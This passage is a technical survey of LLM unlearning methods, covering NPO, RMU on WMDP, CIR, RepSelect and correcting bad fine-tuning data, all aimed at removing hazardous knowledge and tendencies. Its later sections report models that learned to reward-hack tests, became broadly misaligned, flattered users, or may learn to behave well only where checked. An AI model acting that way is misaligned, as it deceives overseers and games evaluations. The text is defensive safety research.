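Negative preference optimization starts from DPO, the method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Let r be an answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. For a preferred answer with ratio r⁺ and a rejected one with ratio r⁻, the DPO loss is

−(1/β) log σ(β log r⁺ − β log r⁻)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β is a positive constant. A forget set contains only rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the preferred answer and double the result:

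L = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Unlike log p, this loss has a floor, since it approaches zero as r does. Differentiating it gives the gradient that gradient ascent would use, multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r = 1, so w = 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. The weight w then falls at a rate that depends on β.

| r | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 |
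|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| One in a billion | Almost 0 | 0.22 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks because r is the ratio for the whole answer, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 30-token answer becomes half as likely, r is about one in a billion. At β = 1, NPO would have effectively stopped lowering the answer's probability long before then. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

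Zhang and colleagues also prove how much the fading weight slows the drift, but only for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier. The proof assumes that the classifier has at least as many parameters as there are examples to forget, and that the examples are nearly at right angles to one another. The distance from the starting point then grows in proportion to the number of steps with gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number with NPO. Ignoring constants, going from 10 steps to 1,000 multiplies the distance by 100 with gradient ascent and by 3 with NPO.

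NPO therefore slows the drift but doesn't stop it. The theorem also measures distance by how much the classifier's scores change on the forget set, so it gives no direct guarantee about other inputs.

### Why a retain loss improved forgetting

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, with and without a *retain loss*, which adds ordinary training on the retain set. They compared each method at the point where its forget quality peaked. When the model had to forget 1 percent of the authors, some older methods scored above the 0.05 needed to pass, but NPO came close to a perfect score. At 5 percent, only versions of NPO passed. At 10 percent, only NPO with a retain loss both passed and kept most of the model's utility.

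NPO with a retain loss also passed when the model had to forget 20 or 30 percent of the authors. At 50 percent, its forget quality was only about 0.001 until the researchers gave the retain loss five times the weight of the NPO loss. Raising that weight to 12 allowed the method to forget 90 percent. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases.

Giving the retain-set loss more weight always raised utility, as expected. Forget quality also rose as the researchers increased the weight from 0 to 2, and fell only when they raised it to 5. They had not expected a loss that works against change to improve forgetting.

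The NPO paper conjectures that the retain loss preserves answer templates and sentence structure while NPO removes the facts. The model would then answer a question about a forgotten author with a fluent sentence that names the wrong genre or birthplace, as the paper's published samples do. The retain model, which is trained without the forgotten data, would answer the same way. The explanation also fits the definition of forget quality, which measures similarity to the retain model, because a model that has lost the template is no closer to the retain model than one that still knows the fact. However, the paper doesn't test templates and facts separately.

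NPO needs a retain loss because its formula gives each answer a single weight, which applies equally to "writes in the genre of" and to "Historical Fiction". The weight limits how far the model moves in response to an answer, but it doesn't protect some parts of the answer more than others. The retain loss protects the format, because training on the remaining authors' answers restores it without restoring the forgotten facts.

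Ji and colleagues found that NPO still reduced utility by 17 percent on average over the three standard TOFU tasks, while their own logit-subtraction method barely reduced it.

### Where the probability goes

Probabilities have to add up to 1, so when training makes one token less likely, others must gain. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) works out which ones for a classifier in which only the last layer changes. A gradient-ascent step of size η against token y lowers its logit by η(1 − p_y) and raises the logit of every other token i by ηp_i, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

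Suppose a model chooses among four tokens and training penalizes one that already has only a 1 percent probability. The table shows one step with η = 1. The last row shows what would happen if the penalized token's logit fell by the same amount and nothing else changed.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Penalized token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70.0% | 20.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
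| After gradient ascent | 80.3% | 13.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| After lowering only its logit | 70.4% | 20.1% | 9.1% | 0.4% |

The penalized token lost less than one percentage point, but the first choice gained ten. Most of that gain came from the second and third choices, which there was no reason to penalize. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. It is strongest when the penalized token was already unlikely. If the step had penalized the 70 percent token instead, that token would have fallen to about 60 percent and the other three would all have gained.

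The model initially assigns the TOFU answers a high probability because it has just trained on them. Once it has forgotten them enough that they become unlikely, each further step of gradient ascent mainly raises the probability of whichever tokens were already most likely at each position. This could explain why collapsed models tend to repeat themselves.

NPO's weight fades as the squeezing effect grows, which should help. But DPO's weight fades in a similar way, and Ren and Sutherland still observed the effect there. Over eight passes of DPO training, every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. The probability shifted to the model's top choice at each position, and the combined log-probability of those choices rose from −113 to −63.

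They reduced the effect by first training the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers, so that DPO would no longer penalize unlikely text. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to an ordinary DPO model's 69 percent of the time, and Claude did so 60 percent of the time.

The squeezing effect is strongest when training penalizes text that the model would almost never write, and a polite model would almost never write most of the comments in a collection of strangers' abuse. Penalizing toxic answers that the model itself produced should do less harm than penalizing those comments. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists machine unlearning among the uses of negative gradients, but the experiments described here concern preference training.

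### Side effects of NPO

When a model unlearns an answer, its most likely alternatives may mean the same thing. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found that NPO lowers the probability of the exact answer while paraphrases of it stay likely. After unlearning, the model's answers were still considerably closer in meaning to the forgotten ones than a retrained model's were. The paper calls this spurious unlearning and attributes it to the squeezing effect. Gradient ascent ended up showing less of it, but only because the model broke down. A test for the original wording would miss the problem, but TOFU should catch part of it because it uses a paraphrase of the right answer.

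*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes a related problem with multiple-choice questions that include the option "I don't know". Models often choose that option after gradient ascent or NPO, but this doesn't mean they are honestly reporting ignorance. Training only lowers the probability of the right answer, and the lost probability can move to any irrelevant option, including "I don't know". The models had become more confident in their first token. The paper also reports that both methods badly damaged world knowledge and instruction-following.

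*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) tested how far the damage spreads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, covering ten topics. Gradient ascent made Llama's perplexity 5.2 times as high on the passages it was meant to forget, 3.8 times as high on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 times as high on other topics. On a logarithmic scale, the increase on other topics was a little over half the increase on the target passages.

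NPO was far milder than gradient ascent, raising perplexity on the forget set by no more than 65 percent in either model. The damage again weakened with distance from the forget set but still reached unrelated topics. NPO did less damage partly because it forgot less, so these figures don't show which method does more harm for the same amount of forgetting.

Su and colleagues also gave Llama multiple-choice questions about the passages after gradient ascent. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 52.1 percent on the forgotten passages, compared with drops of 3.6 points on the same topic and 2.9 points on other topics. These losses are modest given that the model's perplexity had risen fivefold. Gradient ascent seems to have damaged the model's ability to reproduce the wording more than its knowledge of the facts, which is nearly the reverse of what a developer would want.

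### Penalizing only the words that matter

If the problem is that NPO penalizes templates along with facts, one remedy is to leave the templates out of the penalty. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) sorted the words of each answer into unwanted words, which carry the information to forget, and general words. For TOFU, they used ChatGPT to sort the words. For longer texts, they hid one word at a time and had DistilBERT, a small language model, predict it from context. Words it predicted correctly counted as general.

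Penalizing only the unwanted words was not enough to confine the damage to them. Removing 5 percent of the TOFU authors with plain NPO and no retain loss cut utility from 0.76 to 0.11, a drop of about 86 percent. Applying NPO only to the unwanted words still cut utility by 74 percent. The model got worse at predicting the general words, even though the loss didn't penalize them, because both kinds of word depend on the same weights.

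Zhou and colleagues therefore made two further changes, including adding ordinary training on the general words, which works like a retain loss taken from the forget set itself. Utility then fell much more slowly, with about the same forget quality. This result is the best support so far for the conjecture about templates, because the general words are more or less the template.

The second change replaces probabilities with logits. If z is the average logit of the unwanted tokens and z₀ is its original value, the new loss is

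(2/β) log(1 + e^(β(z − z₀)))

This is the NPO loss with log r replaced by z − z₀. Training can lower z only by lowering the unwanted tokens' own logits, whereas it can also lower a token's probability by raising the logits of other tokens, which causes the squeezing effect. In the four-token example, the ideal result is the last row of the table, where the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. In a real model, other logits will still shift somewhat because they all depend on the same weights.

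With all these changes, Zhou and colleagues report utility above 85 percent after forgetting 1 or 5 percent of the authors and 70 percent after forgetting 10 percent. Forget quality in Llama-2-7B stayed above 0.9 throughout.

The results were much weaker on MUSE, a benchmark with far longer texts. The next table shows the results for forgetting the Harry Potter books. The scores measure overlap with the correct text or answer, and the last column covers knowledge the model should keep. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison.

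| Method | Recall of exact text | Knowledge of the books | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.7 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
| Retrained without the books | 13.9 | 30.1 | 69.0 |
| Task vector negation | 98.9 | 41.6 | 67.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | 0.0 | 1.6 | 52.7 |
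| Zhou and colleagues' method with retain loss | 0.3 | 3.0 | 40.2 |

Without a retain loss, the selective method destroyed the model, as NPO did. With a retain loss, it kept almost four times as much knowledge as NPO but less than SimNPO, which doesn't sort words. Even the better methods scored far below the retrained model on knowledge of the books, so they removed more than the model had learned from the books. Negation, by contrast, left nearly everything in place, including the text it was supposed to remove.

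Sorting words also works only when the unwanted content is in particular words, as with a birthplace or a genre. A demeaning stereotype can consist entirely of ordinary words.

### Choosing what goes into the forget set

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *UPCORE*, keep the unlearning method the same and change the forget set, the examples the model is meant to unlearn. They found that the model lost more utility when its internal states varied more across the questions in the forget set. This variance predicted the loss better than the model's confidence or the similarity of the gradients did.

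Their method takes the model's internal state at the end of each question and finds outliers with an *isolation forest*. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random and measures how many splits it takes to isolate each point. Unusual points tend to take fewer. The researchers drop the most unusual 10 percent and run unlearning on the rest.

The test used Llama-3.1-8B and short factual statements grouped by topic. The table gives results averaged over six topics, after ten passes of gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set. The first three columns measure overlap with the correct answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

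| Examples used for unlearning | Facts to forget | Neighboring facts | World facts | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.872 | 0.433 |
| Whole forget set | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.446 | 0.182 |
| Random subset of the same size | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.499 | 0.211 |
| Outliers removed | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.528 | 0.350 |

Dropping the outliers avoided two thirds of the loss in utility, while dropping the same number at random avoided only about an eighth. Utility is again a harmonic mean, so a rise in one very low component could account for much of the gain. The other measures improved much less. Neighboring facts, those about the same subject but outside the forget set, were damaged almost as badly as before.

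The model also forgot the outliers that Patil and colleagues had left out of the training. Its score on them fell from 1 to 0.053 with gradient ascent and to 0.231 with NPO. The method depends on this spillover, since otherwise the model would retain the omitted facts. But the spillover also destroys neighboring facts, and nothing in the training specifies which of the omitted facts the model should forget.

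Patil and colleagues also summarized the trade-off over the whole course of training by plotting utility against forgetting and measuring the area under the curve. Removing outliers raised the area from 0.343 to 0.387 for gradient ascent and from 0.199 to 0.248 for NPO. NPO did worse than gradient ascent here, contrary to the TOFU results. Some of the gap may reflect incomplete forgetting rather than greater damage, because a method that causes less forgetting covers less of the horizontal axis.

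Su and colleagues tried to predict the damage before any unlearning took place. They trained simple statistical models on 80 features of the forget set and the test text, such as how similar the two were in meaning, vocabulary and length. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best model explained 82 percent of the variation in relative damage when the researchers held out one topic at a time, and 71 percent on a final topic reserved for testing. Features that compared the forget set with the test text were more useful than features of either alone. A developer could therefore check whether a forget set is likely to damage the knowledge most worth keeping, but would first need a list of that knowledge.

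## Removing dangerous knowledge compared with removing a tendency

A question about a fact has a right answer, so a researcher can check whether the model still gives it. A tendency such as toxicity, deceptiveness or reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting the test) draws on abilities that the model also needs for harmless work. Experiments only partly support the resulting prediction that facts are easier to remove cleanly. In one comparison, ordinary unlearning methods did less damage when suppressing a tendency than when suppressing hazardous facts, but brief retraining brought the tendency back.

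### The WMDP benchmark

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are a proxy because they cover the precursors, neighbors and components of the most dangerous information but leave out that information itself. An unlearning method should lower a model's accuracy on them toward 25 percent, the level of guessing, while preserving its general knowledge of biology and computer science. The first version had 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026) lists 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

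The unlearning method that came with the benchmark, now called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the model's internal states instead of penalizing its answers. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

‖h − cu‖² on hazardous text, plus α‖h − h₀‖² on ordinary text

Here h is the edited model's internal state, h₀ is the original model's state, u is a random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes the states for hazardous text toward a meaningless vector, so later layers get no useful information from them. The second term is a retain loss applied to internal states instead of words. Hazardous text also contains ordinary biology and English, and only the second term protects those.

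Broad tests make the collateral damage from removing dangerous knowledge look small. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's internal states while it runs. In Zephyr-7B, the method lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1 to 26.5 percent, but lowered MMLU accuracy only from 58.9 to 58.1 percent. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if they all counted equally, a model that fell to random guessing on one average subject would lose only about 0.6 points overall.

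### Damage to neighboring subjects

In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how the damage from unlearning varied with a topic's distance from the target. They extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each one, and had Claude write five questions per article. They then tested eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

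All eight methods reduced accuracy most close to the target, and with most of them accuracy recovered with distance. The recovery was smooth for ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, and TAR, which is designed to withstand retraining, caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier tests of the same methods on MMLU had found little loss. ELM produced nearly the same curve in four model families, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

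The curves probably exaggerate how far the damage spreads. An article can be a neighbor of several WMDP topics, and each question appears about eight times in the data, at different distances. An article far from anthrax may be close to smallpox, so some of the damage plotted at long distances is near another target.

The models also did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on questions about their nearest neighbors. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings instead of the underlying concepts. But questions based on Wikipedia mostly concern harmless facts, which a precise method should spare. They may also be easier to guess, since people who hadn't seen the source facts answered 46 to 48 percent of them correctly. The gap could reflect shallow forgetting, precise forgetting or easier questions.

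### Making updates more selective

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report, explains why the damage spreads. Training a model to make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" could remove the link between France and Paris, but it could also remove the meaning of "capital" or the expectation that a noun follows "is". When the researchers tried this, the model also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75 percent as strongly as it unlearned the fact about Paris.

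Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that the weight update for a fact about Paris overlapped more with the update for a different fact worded the same way in English than with the update for the same fact in another language. The overlap was 84 percent with the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but only 54 percent with the Paris fact in German and 4 percent with it in Portuguese.

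Selective methods are designed to prevent this damage instead of repairing it afterward with a retain loss. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares two gradients for each weight, one for unlearning and one for the retain set, and changes the weight only if their signs agree. If the unlearning gradient for three weights is (0.3, −0.2, 0.5) and the retain gradient is (0.1, 0.4, 0.2), the masked gradient is (0.3, 0, 0.5). The second weight stays fixed because the unlearning step would make the model worse on the retain set.

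The researchers also found that unlearning did the most harm in the attention layers' query and key matrices, which determine what each token attends to, and in the second matrix of each feedforward layer. Changing these disrupted general ability and contributed little to unlearning. The best targets were the first feedforward matrix and, in models that have them, the gate matrices. Model Surgery edits the same gate matrices to reduce toxicity.

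MUDMAN computes its unlearning gradient on a copy of the model that it keeps retraining on the unwanted material, so that the ability stays active enough to locate. Sondej and colleagues report a 40 percent improvement over TAR after retraining, in models with up to about one billion parameters. In the WMDP test, they allowed the MMLU score to fall by at most one point. One of the researchers called the drop in WMDP accuracy "underwhelming" in the comments on the progress report.

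For each token, a weight update is the product of an activation, which is the input to a layer, and a gradient that flows back from the output. Directions that are strong across many texts probably carry general knowledge, so before multiplying the two, CIR removes the average and the 24 strongest directions from the activations, and the average and the 36 strongest from the gradients. This keeps the update away from those directions but leaves them in the model, whereas ProFS uses similar mathematics to delete directions from the weights.

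Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B and stopped when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent. They gave two older methods a limit of 3 percent, because neither achieved much at 0.1 percent. They then retrained each model on other facts from the same field to see whether the removed facts came back. After this retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times as large as the best older method's for biology and 30 times as large for cybersecurity. These ratios are large partly because little of the older methods' effect survived.

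Letting CIR do more damage, up to 1 percent, added little lasting forgetting. Sondej and Yang argue that forgetting is easy to reverse when it comes from breaking shared representations, because an attacker's training data also relies on those representations and training on it will repair them.

### Facts and tendencies under the same method

The progress report warns that tendencies may be harder than facts to separate from general ability. One reason, according to Sondej and Yang, is that CIR treats common directions as irrelevant. This works for a specialized fact because few texts use it. But the representations behind deceptiveness or power-seeking may be common across training texts, so CIR could protect what it should remove.

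Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, tested a later version on both facts about biology, cybersecurity and famous people and the tendencies to encourage animal abuse and flatter the user. RepSelect applies singular value decomposition to the unlearning gradient and shrinks its 512 strongest directions. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest of the 512 shrinks to a hundredth of its size, because the method divides it by ten on the input side and again on the output side. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest directions for the biology data matched words such as "virus" and "the", while weaker ones responded to specialized laboratory topics.

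The researchers gave every method the same limit on how much the model's predictions for Wikipedia text could change. RepSelect kept MMLU accuracy within 1 to 2 percent of the original. After retraining, its reduction in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times that of the best of five other methods, across three models and all five targets.

Before retraining, NPO and RMU barely reduced hazardous biology answers in Llama within the damage limit. On animal abuse, the older methods initially did about as well as RepSelect, but retraining completely undid their effect. The next table shows how well RepSelect's edits withstood retraining, measured by the average probability per token of the unwanted answer.

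| Model and target | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, biology | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, animal abuse | 0.090 | 0.183 |

The paper reports that a 13 percent reduction in per-token probability remained on animal abuse. Sondej and colleagues point out that such reductions multiply across tokens, so a 50-token answer would have only about 0.1 percent of its original probability. That figure applies to one abusive answer in one particular wording, and the model could still give a different one.

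RepSelect also uses an anti-expert but does not subtract it. It trains a LoRA adapter to show the unwanted behavior, computes the update with the adapter switched on, and then discards the adapter. Without the adapter, RepSelect lost 14 to 66 percent of its effect on the two tendencies and the facts about famous people, but none of its effect on WMDP. A well-behaved model rarely shows an abusive tendency, so an update computed on its ordinary internal states may fail to target it.

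The tendency datasets also had closely matched counterparts. For animal abuse, Claude rewrote each harmful exchange with as few changes as possible, such as replacing "torture" with "nurture". For flattery, each prompt had a second, impartial answer. The older methods used these counterparts as a retain set, but retraining still undid the removal, so a closely matched counterpart wasn't enough to make it last.

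The main version of RepSelect did not use the counterparts and looked for common directions in the unwanted text itself. In later tests, finding them in the retain set worked better for both tendencies in all three models, and made almost no difference on WMDP. This is what we would expect from Sondej and Yang's warning, because a direction common in abusive text may represent the abuse, while one common in matched harmless text is more likely to represent shared competence. But the change also helped with facts about famous people, so the advantage isn't limited to tendencies.

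A commenter on the progress report raised a more basic objection, that it isn't clear what information one would remove to eliminate a tendency. If developers can recognize bad behavior, they can penalize it during ordinary training, and the model may then learn to behave well only where its behavior is easy to check. The respondent agreed that simple gradient ascent is much like a negative reward and that the model probably would learn such a rule. The objection is especially relevant to deceptiveness, which none of these experiments tried to remove, because successful deception is hard to recognize and therefore hard to collect for a forget set.

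### An objective designed for toxicity

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, found that RMU, an objective built to remove hazardous knowledge, works poorly on toxicity. Their version of RMU reduced toxicity by 2 to 3 percent, compared with 6 to 24 percent for an objective aimed at toxicity.

For the second objective, they trained a probe at each of nine layers to distinguish toxic text from other text. Each probe gives a direction wᵢ for its layer. Training then minimizes

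(h₁·w₁)² + (h₂·w₂)² + … + (h₉·w₉)²

on toxic text, where hᵢ is the internal state at the last token. The sum is zero when every state is at right angles to its layer's toxicity direction. Separate directions are necessary because toxicity looks different at different depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the directions for two layers was usually below 0.5. A retain loss on Wikipedia text protects general ability.

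The researchers measured retained ability with MMLU and combined it with toxicity in a single score:

(1 − toxicity) × (MMLU accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

A model that guesses on MMLU scores zero, however polite it is.

| Model | Original | RMU | Toxicity objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

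The toxicity objective scored best in every model, but only Llama improved by more than 0.03. Mistral also had one of the largest drops in toxicity, so its small gain suggests that it lost some MMLU accuracy. The tests don't measure fluency, so some of the drop in toxicity could come from worse writing.

The number of layers may explain part of the difference in results between the two objectives. RMU normally steers the states at one layer, and when Atil and colleagues applied the toxicity objective to only one or two layers of Llama, toxicity stayed near its original level. A fairer comparison would apply both objectives to the same nine layers. Atil and colleagues also didn't try the toxicity objective on hazardous knowledge. Their results show that the standard method for removing knowledge works poorly on toxicity, but not that toxicity is harder to remove.

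### Correcting bad examples instead of deleting them

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The obvious defense is to delete the bad examples before training. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compares deleting them with correcting them.

Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 bad medical answers mixed with the same number of ordinary chat examples. Some runs left out a random 10, 25 or 50 percent of the bad answers. Others replaced those answers with correct ones to the same questions, written by another model. The rest of the data and the number of training steps stayed the same. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers to 56 open-ended questions that a judge model rated as misaligned, averaged over three training runs. It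 was 28.5 percent when the training data included all the bad answers.

| Share of bad answers changed | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10 percent could be due to chance, but those at 25 and 50 percent were statistically significant. Correction also beat deletion by 5.1 points in Gemma-4-12B and by 14.9 points in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice.

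Dilution can't fully explain why correcting bad answers works better than deleting them. Correction keeps the dataset at full size, so the remaining bad answers make up a smaller share of it than they would after deleting the same number. But after half of the bad answers were deleted, a third of the training data was still bad and the misalignment rate was 26.3 percent. After a quarter were corrected, more of the data was bad, 37.5 percent, but the rate was only 19.5 percent.

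Correction also improved the model's medical answers. A judge scored answers to 200 held-out questions out of 100. Correcting 25 percent of the bad training answers led to scores 12.9 points higher than deleting the same answers, and at 50 percent the difference was 26.1 points. On multiple-choice medical tests, every fine-tuned model scored within one point of the original, although the judged quality of their answers differed by more than 50 points.

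Correct content seems to matter more than new wording. Paraphrasing 10 percent of the bad answers while keeping their advice left the rate at 29.6 percent. Correct answers to other medical questions also helped. When Epifano replaced a quarter of the bad answers with the same number of these, the rate was 23.1 percent, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction.

In the reward-hacking experiment, Epifano trained a model on 605 examples of exploiting a test, mixed with ordinary data. The trained model scored 63.5 out of 100 for hacking on new tasks, compared with 20.9 for the original. Deleting a quarter of the hacking examples lowered the score by only 0.2 points. Replacing them with honest attempts at the same tasks lowered the score by 21.0 points more than deletion did, and raised the quality of the work by 14.7 points. The 21.0-point reduction narrowly missed the 21.3-point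 threshold for success that Epifano had set in advance. The model never became broadly misaligned, so this result applies only to reward hacking.

### Repairing a model that is already misaligned

Epifano also took the models trained on all the bad medical answers and trained them for another 107 steps on one of three datasets with 1,712 examples each. The first had corrected answers to questions from the bad data, the second had correct answers to other medical questions, and the third had generic chat. The quality scores below are rounded because they come from reported differences.

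| Further training | Misalignment rate | Medical answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 22 |
| Generic chat | 14.9% | 60 |
| Correct answers, other medical questions | 2.5% | 73 |
| Corrected answers, same questions | 2.4% | 75 |

The original Qwen model scored 85.5 for answer quality, so the repair was incomplete. But it worked about as well without the original bad questions, using good answers from the same field, and even generic chat removed almost half of the misalignment.

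These results support replacing a behavior rather than subtracting it when a developer can say what the model should do instead. A bad answer and its correction share a question, a subject and a format. Training on the correction reinforces what they share, whereas gradient ascent on the bad answer would weaken it. Liu and colleagues' film-review experiment also worked far better with a positive expert than without one.

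Epifano didn't compare correction with negation, NPO or any other form of subtraction. The medical setup would be too easy a test for negation, because all of the misalignment came from one known adapter, and subtracting that adapter at full strength would restore the original model exactly, with its answer quality of 85.5. A useful comparison would need a fine-tune that also taught the model something worth keeping.

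The experiments also don't show whether the repair removed the tendency or only suppressed it. Epifano didn't test whether the repair survives further training, or whether prompts resembling the bad medical data could bring the misalignment back. All the medical and financial models used a very small adapter on a single layer, so full fine-tuning could give different results. Correction also requires a person or another model to supply the right answer, which is easy enough for common medical questions but harder when a deceptive answer looks correct.
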